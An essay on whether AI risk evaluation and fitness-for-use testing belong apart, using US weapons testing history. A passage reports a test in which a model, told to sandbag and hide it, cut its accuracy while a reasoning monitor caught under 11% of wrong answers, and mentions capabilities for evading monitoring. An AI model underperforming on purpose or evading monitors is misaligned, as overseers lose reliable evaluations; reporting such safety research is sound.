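# Should AI Risk Evaluation Be Separated from Fitness-for-Use Testing? The Record of Weapons Testing

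## The two kinds of test, in weapons and in AI

AI evaluation is the testing of what artificial intelligence systems can do and how they behave. Before an advanced system is released, testers need to learn what serious harm it could cause, through misuse or its own behavior, and whether it does its job for the people who will rely on it. Governments and AI companies have to decide whether one body should answer both questions. The American military faced a comparable choice, and since the early 1970s it has divided weapons testing between testers who check a design against its specifications and testers who try the weapon in the field with ordinary troops.

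In a hospital, the two kinds of test can give very different answers. In January 2026, HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai were among the hospital groups rolling out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for clinicians (Axios, *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026). By September the tool could read patients' records. OpenAI reported in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that physicians had judged the tool's answers in 27 clinical uses, such as medication review, and found 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. OpenAI did not name the model that the physicians rated.

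Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published results on both questions in one document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of clinicians' tasks, and beat the four earlier models in the comparison. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control. Hospital networks run on browsers and operating systems, so without safeguards, a model with these skills could help an attacker break into a hospital where doctors use it.

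### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens alongside engineers while they are still building a system. Testers check parts of the system, and then the whole, against written requirements. In the Department of the Air Force (DAF), this covers components, the integration of hardware and software, and the quality of production units, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). For aircraft, the basic concern is whether they are safe to fly.

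Operational testing comes closer to war. Congress defined it in section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions", of weapons, equipment or munitions, to determine their effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". This definition rules out easier tests, such as one in which a manufacturer's best engineers operate the weapon, because they are not typical users. Under section 4171 of the same title, a programme also cannot satisfy the requirement with computer modelling, simulation or a study of design documents alone.

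A system is effective if it accomplishes its mission, and suitable if a unit in the field can keep it reliable, safe, available and supported. A gun that hits its targets and breaks down every other day is effective but not suitable.

Engineers use a more general pair of terms for the same contrast, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, matches developmental testing to verification and operational testing to validation. Suppose an army orders a radio that must weigh less than five kilograms and reach twenty kilometres. Engineers measure its weight and range, and it meets both requirements. Soldiers then take it on a winter exercise and find they cannot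 change channels with gloves on. Because the requirements did not mention gloves, the radio passes verification, but it fails validation.

Requirements can also become outdated. The Defense Science Board noted that planners set them early in a programme, based on their best guess about the enemy, while the final operational test may come years later. By then adversaries have improved their weapons, so a system can meet its specifications exactly and still be inadequate against the current threat.

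A major weapon programme moves through a series of decision points. At Milestone A, officials approve a test strategy and the technology begins to mature. Milestone B starts the main engineering phase, when much of the developmental testing takes place and operational testers make their own early assessments. Milestone C starts production, initially in small numbers. Ordinary troops then try production units, or units representative of them, in the initial operational test. After that test, officials decide whether to buy the weapon in quantity, which is called the full-rate production decision.

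Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not make that last decision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, which created the Director's office in 1983. The Director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. DAU's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, adds survivability to effectiveness and suitability. Some of the evidence on survivability comes from live-fire testing, in which testers fire realistic munitions at a combat-ready system.

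An aircraft that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. The National Academies found that this clear order had worked well for most Air Force weapons over 70 years, but that it fails for AI because developers have to keep retraining and retesting a model as conditions in the field change.

### Risk evaluation and fitness-for-use testing

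Risk evaluation assesses the serious harm that an AI model could cause, whether through misuse or through its own conduct. Its main form is dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures how much a model can contribute to acts such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Fitness-for-use testing assesses whether a system works well and reliably enough for a given task, set of users and setting. Risk evaluators look for the worst a model can do when someone pushes it hard, while fitness testers look at how it typically performs with typical users.

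To find the worst a model can do, testers draw out its full capabilities by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's idea of a Critical model assumes this effort. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", meaning in the hands of a determined and well-equipped user.

Weak elicitation can reverse a result. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model answered 63% correctly, below the experts' score of 80%, which was the threshold. But it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to avoid understating the model's ability, the score rose to 90%. For some other tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual trained refusals. It still called its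 results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better tools or more training might bring out more.

A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to do so on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform unprompted. OpenAI still concluded that it would probably not catch such behaviour reliably.

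The two kinds of test are also scored differently. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's code engine, a model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any attempt achieves full code execution. This suits a test of risk, because an attacker can usually try again. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 20%, the chance is 67% over five attempts and 89% over ten, but a doctor who asks only once has a 20% chance of success. On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, partly because needlessly long answers are less useful to a clinician.

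Risk testers and fitness testers may be examining different versions of a product. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's capabilities with OpenAI's production filters switched off. Hospitals get a model with its filters on. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, so the measures that satisfy a risk evaluator can leave a hospital with a worse assistant. A fitness tester who sees only the filtered product learns little about what the model could do without the filters.

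A model can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Astra outperformed its predecessors on clinicians' tasks but also crossed a threshold that led OpenAI to delay parts of its release. In the more ordinary reverse case, a small model that is too weak to attack a network may also be too weak to notice a dangerous combination of drugs, which makes it harmless to a hospital's computers but unfit for its wards. The word "safe" tends to obscure this difference. The physicians who rated 99.1% of answers safe were judging medical content, and their ratings could not measure what the model might do to a server.

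Fitness-for-use testing is the less settled of the two in AI. In August 2026 the American standards agency NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, with a four-stage method by which an organisation can build a test around its own goals. NIST was still asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Existing tests also fall some way short of the military idea of a field test. HealthBench Professional, for example, contains clinical questions but does not test a system with staff under working conditions on a ward. The two kinds of AI test are therefore only partly like the two kinds of weapons test, and any comparison needs an argument for how far the likeness holds.

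### Five kinds of independence

Most proposals for better testing of weapons or AI call for an "independent" tester. Independence can refer to at least five things: who appoints the tester, who pays them, who they report to, what they may see, and whether they may publish. A tester can be independent in only some of these respects.

The President appoints the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from civilian life, with the consent of the Senate and without regard to party. Under Title 10, section 139 of the U.S. Code, the President may also remove the Director, but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

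The same official is less secure on money. The Director's office has its own line in the President's budget, but each weapon's programme pays for its own operational tests. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) explained that programme staff would rather spend on development than on testing, and that the programmes in the deepest trouble may end up with the smallest test budgets. Congress partly remedied this in section 4171 of the U.S. Code, which bars operational testing of a major programme until the Director has approved the plan, including the level of funding, in writing.

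Before the reforms of the early 1970s, according to the National Research Council, layers of bureaucracy separated each service's testers from its chief, and test results almost never reached decision-makers directly. The Director can now take a view straight to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. Congress must receive the same report on a weapon that the Secretary received, and the Secretary may attach comments but may not edit it.

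What testers can find out depends on their access, and independence from the developer does not guarantee it. The Director may see any record or data in the Department of Defense that the work requires, including the data behind simulations, and may send observers to operational tests. AI testers often have less access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of the summaries of that reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The institute also had limited time and did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, as OpenAI acknowledged in the system card.

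The Director reports to Congress every year and must supply an unclassified version if the report is classified. The armed services may comment on the draft, but section 139 of the U.S. Code allows the Director to issue the report without waiting for late comments. The British institute's findings on Astra, by contrast, appeared in OpenAI's own document. OpenAI included some unflattering findings, such as the conclusion that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. But readers of a developer's document can't easily tell what an outside tester would have published alone.

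### Independence from the developer and between testers

The separation discussed so far is between the tester and whoever builds or buys the system. It is easily confused with the separation between the two testers. Congress required both in the law on weapons. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code separates testers from developers by barring a contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of their own product, except in roles they would also fill in combat. Section 139 keeps the two testers separate by forbidding giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond offering advice.

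Independence from the developer and separation between the two kinds of test can each exist without the other. A public agency with no ties to any AI company could run both the risk evaluations and the fitness-for-use tests. A company could also assign them to two departments that never speak to each other, though both would still answer to the same chief executive.

The reasons for the two arrangements differ as well. According to the National Research Council, programme managers are promoted for getting their weapon to the next milestone, so they have an incentive to keep bad news from Congress. Legislators recognised this in the early 1980s, and it was a primary motive for creating the operational test office. The pressure also affects small decisions, such as which apparent failures in a test will count. A "scoring conference" of six to eight people makes that decision, and some of them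 represent the programme manager.

All of that is a good argument for keeping testers independent of builders, but it does not show that one independent tester would do a worse job than two. The 1998 study's panel called independent assessment "vitally important" to buying weapons and also supported combining developmental and operational tests and pooling their information, apparently seeing no conflict between the two positions.

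Separating the testers from each other therefore needs its own justification. A tester who approved a design early may be slow to condemn it later, and if both kinds of test share a budget, the more urgent one may leave too little money for the other. The skills differ too, since an expert at breaking into networks may know nothing about how a hospital ward works. But two separate testers may pay twice for the same facilities, and each may have only part of the evidence. They may also leave a hazard unexamined because each believes the other has looked at it.

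## The Sergeant York gun, the Bradley vehicle and the laws that followed

The American reformers of the early 1970s wanted to take field testing away from the people who built and bought weapons. They did not start from a theory about two kinds of tester, and the division between testers came about partly as a by-product.

### The 1970 panel and "fly before you buy"

The Air Force had already tried an independent field tester. From 1948 its Air Proving Ground Command tested new weapons in conditions as close to combat as it could arrange and reported directly to the chief of staff. But by 1956, under the rules, the command came in only at phase seven of eight, when units in the field often already had the aircraft. The service's own history, *Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation, 1941-1973*, describes growing doubts about the value of such late testing. In 1957 the Air Force cut the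 command's budget and put the testers under the research and development command. A Defense Department study later found severe operational deficiencies in 21 of 22 major weapon systems used in Vietnam between 1965 and 1970.

In July 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which President Nixon had appointed a year earlier to examine the Pentagon's management, published its findings. Hutchison (2014), in *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation*, quotes the parts on testing. The panel thought developmental testing was basically sound, but operational testing was "too infrequent, poorly designed and executed, and generally inadequate". It also warned that evaluators lose their objectivity when they work under a weapon's developers or share the developers' duties. But it proposed a single Defense Test Agency to oversee both developmental and operational testing.

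David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, acted on the findings within months. His rule, "fly before you buy", meant that the Pentagon should test a weapon properly before buying it in quantity. In February 1971 he gave each service until the end of June to assign operational testing to an organisation "separate and distinct from the developing command" that would report directly to the service's chief. The same memorandum created a Deputy Director for Test and Evaluation in the Secretary's office, and later memoranda gave this official an independent say before each production decision. In November Congress also began requiring operational test results.

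Packard's design separated operational testers from developers within the services, but at the top of the department one official oversaw both developmental and operational testing. Critics in Congress came to see it as a weakness that this official worked for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, who was also the department's chief buyer of weapons.

### The Air Force's reluctance

Some members of the Air Staff had bad memories of the Proving Ground Command and looked for alternatives to a new independent agency. For a while, the leadership decided that the commands that developed aircraft would usually do the developmental tests and the commands that flew them would do the operational tests.

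That separated the two kinds of test but did not make testing independent of the user as well as the builder, as the panel had asked. A command that has waited years for a new aircraft wants it soon. Between 1958 and 1973, the Air Force left operational testing to its major commands, which often put quick deployment ahead of thorough trials. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines government programmes for Congress, later saw the same eagerness in the Army. *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984) reported that the Army's user representatives had recommended moving ahead in every case GAO examined, including several with serious technical problems.

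A new chief of staff, General George Brown, ended the argument in September 1973 by ordering his staff to plan an independent agency. The Air Force Test and Evaluation Center opened on 1 January 1974 with about 200 people. It owned none of the systems it tested and depended on the major commands for much of its money and most of its test teams. After a year it was responsible for 32 programmes, while the commands kept testing those that interested them. Even so, by fiscal 1983 the Department of Defense reported that every service had a test agency independent of developers and users.

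### An accelerated gun

The Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun shows how little that independence could achieve when a programme was rushed. In 1977 the Army was relying on the Vulcan, a 20-millimetre gun that could neither repel attack helicopters nor keep up with the new tanks, according to Major Michael Ditton's case study for the Department of the Army (1988). The Sergeant York, its replacement, would have twin 40-millimetre guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion and to have the first in service in about six and a half years. Seven comparable Army weapons had taken an average of nearly twelve years, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986).

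The Army saved time mainly by testing less before production. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics had 29 months to build competing prototypes with minimal supervision. They had to meet 12 firm requirements but could trade away any of 43 others to save money, and Ford gave up night vision. The Army would then choose the winner based on one short test that combined developmental and operational testing. Production would begin before engineers finished the design. Cold-weather and durability trials would come later, as would most of the evidence on whether ordinary soldiers could operate and repair the gun.

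The plan looked reasonable at first. The tank chassis, guns and radar were all proven equipment, so the Army expected only combining them to be difficult. It also negotiated fixed prices and an unusually broad warranty. But when the prototypes arrived in 1980, both were much less mature than the Army had expected. GAO had advised in January 1980 against choosing a winner too early. The Army chose Ford anyway, and in May 1981 it signed a contract with three yearly production options. The Army had to exercise each option by a fixed date, regardless of how well the gun had been shown to work by then, so an official who waited for better evidence risked losing a good price.

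### What reached the decision-makers

A "check test" from November 1981 to January 1982 did not show that Ford had corrected all the faults found in the competition. In February, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) warned that no reliable assessment of the gun was yet possible. Officials approved production in May.

After a tip to a fraud hotline, the Pentagon's Inspector General, Joseph Sherick, investigated the basis for that decision. It required operational test data, which had not been available. Sherick told the Senate that developmental results had instead been presented in a way that made them look operational, in testimony reproduced in Ditton's study for the Department of the Army. Acquisition Talk's *Prediction problems in the acquisition process* (2019) quotes him as also blaming the hands-off strategy itself, which had "afforded minimal test information to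 the Government". A combined test makes it easier for developmental results to pass as operational ones, because the officials who read the results have to know which came from battlefield-like conditions.

The next big test was supposed to be seven months of reliability trials. After three attempts to show that Ford's prototype was ready, the Army's test agencies judged it unfit for testing and gave up. The contractor and the project manager then ran some reliability tests themselves. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) criticised this departure from normal practice. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles to demonstrate durability. Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told the Senate that it fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress mentioned only that there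 were fewer events than planned.

While the project manager was calling the gun's many technical problems low risk, the Army agency that evaluated developmental tests warned that exercising the contract options before the performance tests were complete was extremely risky. The operational testers had listed the gun's failures in mission performance, survivability and reliability. But they had not worked out how many aircraft the gun would miss because of those failures, how much repair or extra crew it would need, or whether it would still beat the Vulcan. This left the doubters with a less complete argument than the officials who wanted to continue.

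GAO thought this was a problem of organisation. The Army had plenty of capable evaluators, but each studied one part of the weapon with limited knowledge of the others' work. At the decisive meetings, the operational test agency presented the developmental findings as well as its own, often without the technical expertise to defend them. It kept its distance from other evaluators "in the interest of maintaining its independence". GAO proposed that one agency combine all the evidence, and the Army agreed to let the operational testers try this for about two and a half years. GAO's diagnosis was a well-informed judgment based on scores of interviews and four weapon programmes, but GAO did not measure the effect. Even so, it is an early warning from auditors who wanted stronger testing that separate testers can weaken one another's case.

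### The tests of 1984 and 1985

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering then told the Army not to take up the third option without solid results. In July the Army tested three guns for five days. The guns hit moving targets, and crews with little training coped well, but the guns had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks and performed poorly against electronic jamming at longer distances. They took 10 to 11 seconds to react to hovering helicopters, while the contract allowed eight. The test was too small and artificial to support firm conclusions.

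By then the gun was getting terrible press, some of it undeserved. Reporters who saw a film of the 1985 tests concluded that the Army had faked hits by blowing up its target drones from the ground. The Department of the Army study cites an eyewitness who said the gun had hit the drones and knocked them out of control before the safety officer destroyed them.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back further production until the Army had done two larger tests. In the first, which ran from December 1984 to May 1985, testers compared the gun with its contract. It met 141 of the 163 specifications they tested, or 87%. In the second, from April to June 1985, soldiers used it in simulated battles. GAO compiled the results for reliability and repair:

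| Measure | Test | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | Developmental | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | Developmental | 37 | 21 |
| Time available for operations | Operational | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average time to repair | Operational | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on the level of repair | 2 hours |

The 64% figure left out time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. The Army's operational test agency estimated that the gun would have been available only 33% of the time with those delays included.

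It was harder to determine whether the gun protected the forces it defended. Before the test, the Army had decided that the Sergeant York would count as effective if the force it defended lost 27 to 36% less to air attack than a force defended by the Vulcan. The testers obtained 51 valid half-hour trials, and four groups of officials drew different conclusions from them.

The centre that ran the experiment doubted that 51 varied trials could support a firm conclusion, so it gave more weight to the Sergeant York's 1,200 or so opportunities to engage an aircraft. It judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency made the sample even smaller by dropping some trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the criterion. In its official assessment, finished on 22 August 1985, the Army called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan.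 The Pentagon's new operational test office used the same data and found that the gun did not adequately protect the force, was only a marginal improvement, and broke down too often to be suitable for combat.

GAO pointed out that the evaluations had become more favourable as they moved up through the Army. The Defense Department disputed that account, saying that the first evaluation was an early look, written before anyone had analysed all the trials, and that later assessments used more and better data. The department may well be right about the sequence, but that doesn't explain why the operational test office disagreed. Weinberger accepted that office's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August, after Ford had delivered 64 guns and the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

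The Army had a reasonable case on several points. Costs had stayed stable, which was rare. Even the delayed schedule was shorter than the average for the weapons GAO compared. A similar strategy had put a rocket launcher into service in just over six years, although that weapon was simpler and did not have to find moving targets. The Army also admitted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters that hovered beyond its reach. Its designers had worked to a range of four kilometres, but by 1985 Soviet helicopters could attack from about six. Meeting more of the specifications would not have solved this problem, because the specifications themselves were out of date. The warranty would not have helped either, since it covered the contract's specifications and not performance in the field.

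It is less certain how far the rushed testing was to blame. GAO concluded that no one could separate its effect from that of the gun's technical problems, which might have caused a slower programme to fail too. More testing would at least have revealed those problems before the Army had ordered 146 guns.

### The law of 1983

Congress had already created the operational test office when the gun was cancelled. The President signed the law on 24 September 1983, more than a year after the Army had started production and nearly two years before the cancellation.

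The complaints behind it were older and more general. GAO had criticised poorly planned tests in 1972 and unrealistic Army tests in 1979. At a Senate hearing in June 1983, its officials testified that the services lacked aerial targets and equipment to simulate enemy electronics. Their summary, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), concluded that the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with "little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities". Senator William Roth told the same hearing that a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own", because contractors want to start production and officials have their reputations at stake. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reprints the remarks. The Sergeant York was already in trouble by then, but it was one of several cases. GAO found in 1985 that the F/A-18 fighter, the B-1B bomber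 and two missiles had also gone into production with too little operational testing.

The bill had support from both parties. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, by POGO, an advocacy group that has long defended the office, credits a caucus of reformers in Congress and the senators David Pryor, Roth, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley. John Tower, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and senior Pentagon officials opposed the bill. The Senate approved it 91 to 5 as an amendment to the defence bill.

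The new Director answered to the Secretary of Defense and Congress instead of the department's chief buyer. He set policy for operational testing, approved test plans and reported on the results. Packard's old Deputy Director for Test and Evaluation kept only developmental testing and got a new title to reflect this. Congress had thus separated the two kinds of testing at the top of the Pentagon by moving operational testing out of the acquisition office, while developmental testing stayed there.

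Congress did not give the Director the power to stop a weapon. The Director must report before full-rate production, but the report does not have to be favourable. The National Research Council wrote in 1998 that the decision to proceed remained with the Pentagon's acquisition chief. The services still ran the tests. The reporting requirement applied only to production beyond an initial low rate, so a programme could build its first weapons before anyone had shown that they worked in the field. GAO pointed out this gap in 1986, because the Sergeant York had entered production without any confirmation that it could protect troops from helicopters.

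The first Director took office in April 1985, the month the gun's last field test began. The office could give the Secretary a second interpretation of the Army's data, though it had no power to cancel the gun. In this case the Secretary preferred the office's interpretation to the Army's.

### The Bradley and the live-fire law

A second dispute was under way at the same time over the Bradley, a vehicle that worked. It carries infantry into battle alongside tanks and has its own cannon and anti-tank missiles. The Army was already producing it when James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's testing staff, asked what would happen to the soldiers inside if an anti-tank weapon hit it.

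Burton wanted testers to fill a Bradley with fuel, load it with live ammunition, and fire Soviet weapons at it to see what would happen, including some weapons that everyone knew would penetrate its aluminium armour. In 1984 the Pentagon set up a joint programme for live-fire tests. But the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred to start with smaller, controlled shots at components and partly equipped vehicles, and to use the measurements to improve its computer models of damage.

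The laboratory had serious objections to the test. A fully loaded vehicle may burn out after one hit, destroying an expensive machine and much of the evidence about what happened inside it. A handful of shots at random points also gives poor statistics, whereas a good model can estimate the effect of thousands of shots. Finally, the laboratory's researchers saw little point in proving that a heavy weapon could pierce light armour. Burton thought this last objection missed the purpose of the test. Some rounds would certainly get through in a war, so the Army needed to know how many soldiers would die when they did, and whether a different vehicle layout would save some of them.

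After the dispute reached Congress, the Army fired at combat-loaded vehicles. These shots drew attention to what happens after a round gets in, when ammunition and fuel can catch fire and fragments from the inside of the hull can hit the crew. The next version of the Bradley had more armour, liners to catch fragments, and ammunition stowed in safer places. The Army could fairly say that its own engineers designed those improvements with the help of controlled tests, though Burton's side could reply that the improvements came only after the argument over realistic shots.

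In late 1986 Congress made such tests a general requirement. Under the live-fire law, now section 4172 of Title 10, a new vehicle, ship or aircraft meant to protect its crew in combat cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired at it with the kind of munitions it is likely to face. During the test it must carry the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in battle, and testers must pay particular attention to casualties. New munitions and missiles need a similar test of their lethality. Congress also took some account of the Army's objection about cost by letting the Secretary of Defense waive the full test where it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but the Secretary must tell Congress how the Pentagon will assess the weapon instead.

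Live-fire testing is the kind of military testing most similar to AI risk evaluation because its purpose is to find harm. Developmental testers check whether a system meets its specifications, and operational testers check whether it can carry out its mission. Live-fire testers assume that an attack will at least partly succeed and measure the harm it does. A Bradley could meet every specification and carry out its mission well, but still burn with its crew inside when hit.

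The argument over loading the vehicle also has a close counterpart in elicitation. Firing at a Bradley with no ammunition inside is a little like testing a model's dangerous knowledge while its trained refusals are still on. Both tests give a real measurement, but they understate the harm that an enemy or a determined user could cause. The Army's best objection carries less weight for AI, because a model survives its test and evaluators can run it again.

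The likeness is only partial. Shooting at a vehicle tests the danger to its own crew, whereas AI risk evaluators worry mostly about harm to other people. Lethality tests do measure harm to others, but the buyer wants a high score on them.

By 1998, according to the National Research Council, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also oversaw live-fire testing of vulnerability and lethality. The Pentagon had thus put its closest equivalent of risk evaluation in the same office as its tests of fitness for use, and kept both separate from the developers.

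## What the independent test office changed, and what the cuts of 2025 removed

In 1993, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a panel advising the Defense Department on acquisition law concluded that the operational test office was getting in the way of reform. The panel objected to oversight it considered unnecessary, to the detail the office wanted in reports, and to limits on what the services and their contractors could do in tests. The next year the department asked Congress to reduce the office's scope and authority. GAO testified against this, arguing that the department had not documented the problems it perceived, and Congress did not adopt the proposal.

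Senators Roth and Grassley, two of the reformers behind the 1983 law, asked the auditors to find out what the office had achieved.

### Thirteen weapon programmes

Between June 1996 and March 1997 the auditors studied 13 expensive weapons from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Some were years away from their first operational test, and others were already in full production. The auditors put structured questionnaires to 12 of the office's staff and 27 testers from the services, then checked the answers against test plans, reports and letters where they could. They recorded five kinds of effect:

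| Effect of the office's involvement | Programmes affected, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| More realistic test conditions | 9 |
| More testing than the service had proposed | 8 |
| Better collection or analysis of data | 7 |
| Further operational testing after the first round | 6 |
| A conclusion different from the service's | 5 |

Realism often depended on who operated the equipment. In tests of the Tomahawk cruise missile, the office helped ensure that only ships' crews took part. For a new radar on the AWACS surveillance aircraft, it insisted on typical crews, which excluded people who had flown the engineering and developmental test flights because they knew the radar too well.

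Disagreements over conclusions could be quite basic. Joint STARS is an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. When hills blocked the radar, the Air Force's testers wanted to record "nothing significant to report". The office objected that the crew could not see anything.

Some of the effects were still only changes to test plans. The office had changed the plan for the F-22 fighter's initial operational test, but that test was not due until 2002, so nobody yet knew what the change would reveal. For three other weapons, the study gives enough detail to show what the office asked for and what resulted.

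### The Javelin missile

The Javelin is a portable anti-tank missile fired from a reusable launch unit. After its initial operational test in 1993, the Army reported that it was suitable for combat. The office disagreed. It excluded reliability data from before the test because the conditions had been unrealistic, and on the remaining data the launch unit failed its reliability requirement. The Army's own operational test agency wanted the programme manager to run another test, and the office supported this.

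The Army then made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin. It argued that the altered weapon had passed its technical tests and that this was enough assurance. It did not plan another operational test until 1998, more than a year after full-rate production began. The office insisted on an operational test before the production decision, due in 1997.

It also required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube when the gunner pulled the trigger. The Army traced the fault to the wiring harness of a restraining pin on the outside of the weapon and redesigned it. The test also confirmed that the changes to the launch unit had made it reliable. While planning the test, the office had noticed that the Army had no written tactics for the Javelin, so the Army wrote some.

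The Javelin is the study's best evidence that technical tests cannot replace field tests. The missile had passed the Army's technical tests with a fault that could have kept it from firing in combat. But testers found the fault because they included a long carry, and any tester who thought to do so could have found it. The Army's test agency already wanted more testing, and the office added the authority to make the programme manager agree to it before production.

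### Paratroopers and the C-17

The C-17 is a large Air Force transport aircraft. One of its intended jobs was to drop a brigade of paratroopers with their equipment, which requires many aircraft to fly close together. The Air Force saw no need to test such a drop before the full-rate production decision and proposed to work out the aircraft's role in airdrops afterwards. The office insisted on a drop with a representative part of a brigade.

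The tests showed that the turbulent air behind one aircraft could make parachutes from others swing, partly deflate or collapse, which could have badly hurt or killed paratroopers. The Air Force responded by keeping the aircraft five and a half minutes apart, but a brigade drop then took two and a half hours. The Army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes. In 1997 it had still not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation.

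The Pentagon approved full-rate production even though the aircraft had not met its objectives for brigade airdrops. The earlier test did not change that decision. The best argument for the test's value is that the Army learned about the danger before it planned a real operation around the aircraft, and that the Army and the Air Force then had a reason to keep working on the problem.

### The Longbow helicopter

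The Longbow was an upgraded Apache attack helicopter with a radar above its rotor. The office insisted that a company of older Apaches take part in the same gunnery exercises and mock battles. It also insisted that the Army judge the new model against a standard of 20% improvement, which the Army had not formally written into its test plan. The office also wanted the tests to count targets killed and helicopters lost.

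Testers recorded 300 "instances of lethality" for the new Longbow Apache and 75 for the older Apache, and found the Longbow about eight times as survivable. The older Apaches had 34 friendly-fire incidents and the Longbows had none. Without the older helicopters in the exercise, nobody could have said whether 300 was a good score. The comparison gave the Army much stronger evidence for its new helicopter, whereas the Sergeant York had looked worse when tested against the weapon it was meant to replace.

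The office had also demanded tough air defences in the mock battles, which exposed a weakness in a seemingly cheaper plan to buy some of the new helicopters without the radar. The helicopters with radar could not suppress the defences enough for the others to move into position safely, which raised the question of how many of each to buy.

The office analysed the data itself and found that in over half of the engagements, crews had used a firing technique that let them take cover as soon as they detected a moving target and shoot from there. The Army's report had left this out. Nobody had expected crews to use the technique so much. It was not in the Longbow's tactics and had received little or no developmental testing, so its chance of hitting a target was unknown. The Army planned to fire eight to ten missiles in August 1998 to find out.

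This last finding matters for any plan to separate two kinds of tester. Ordinary users had found a way to use the weapon that its engineers had hardly tested, and their discovery was useful only because it went back to people who could measure the technique properly.

### Where the office's influence came from

GAO called the office's independence, and the resulting authority to report directly to Congress, "the foundation of its effectiveness". Programme managers had to balance performance, cost and schedule, while the office cared only about performance in operational tests. The two sides therefore argued about how, how much and when to test, but not about whether to test.

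The office could win some of these arguments because the services needed its approval for their test plans, and because a programme manager who ignored its objections could expect legislators to read about them.

The services' testers mostly welcomed this. The commander of the Air Force's test agency criticised the office's handling of several major weapons but still thought the services benefited from its right to go to Congress. Lower-ranking testers told the auditors that an unpopular position was easier to defend when the office separately took their side. Much of the office's influence therefore worked through the service test agencies, as it had with the Javelin.

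The auditors also saw ways the office could lose its independence without any change in the law. Since 1995 the Pentagon had wanted testers to join working teams run by programme managers, to settle problems early. One member of the office's staff described being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people who were trying to reach agreement. Others had more of these meetings than they could attend. The Pentagon's Inspector General recommended that the office take part without a vote.

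The study did not compare the office with a single independent body responsible for both developmental and operational testing, so none of this shows that the two groups of testers should be separate from each other. GAO did find in 1990 that the Director's influence over the services' developmental test equipment put the office's independence at risk. In 1997 it warned that if officials replaced operational tests with data from contractors' tests or trials of components, the office would have no control over the quality of the evidence. A single body in charge of all the tests would not have that last problem, although it might have others.

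### The complaint about cost and delay

Service testers often complained that the office demanded more tests than they had proposed. They considered the extra tests unnecessary for judging the weapon, or unrealistic given the people and equipment they had. Programme officials thought meeting the office's requests was often a poor use of time and money.

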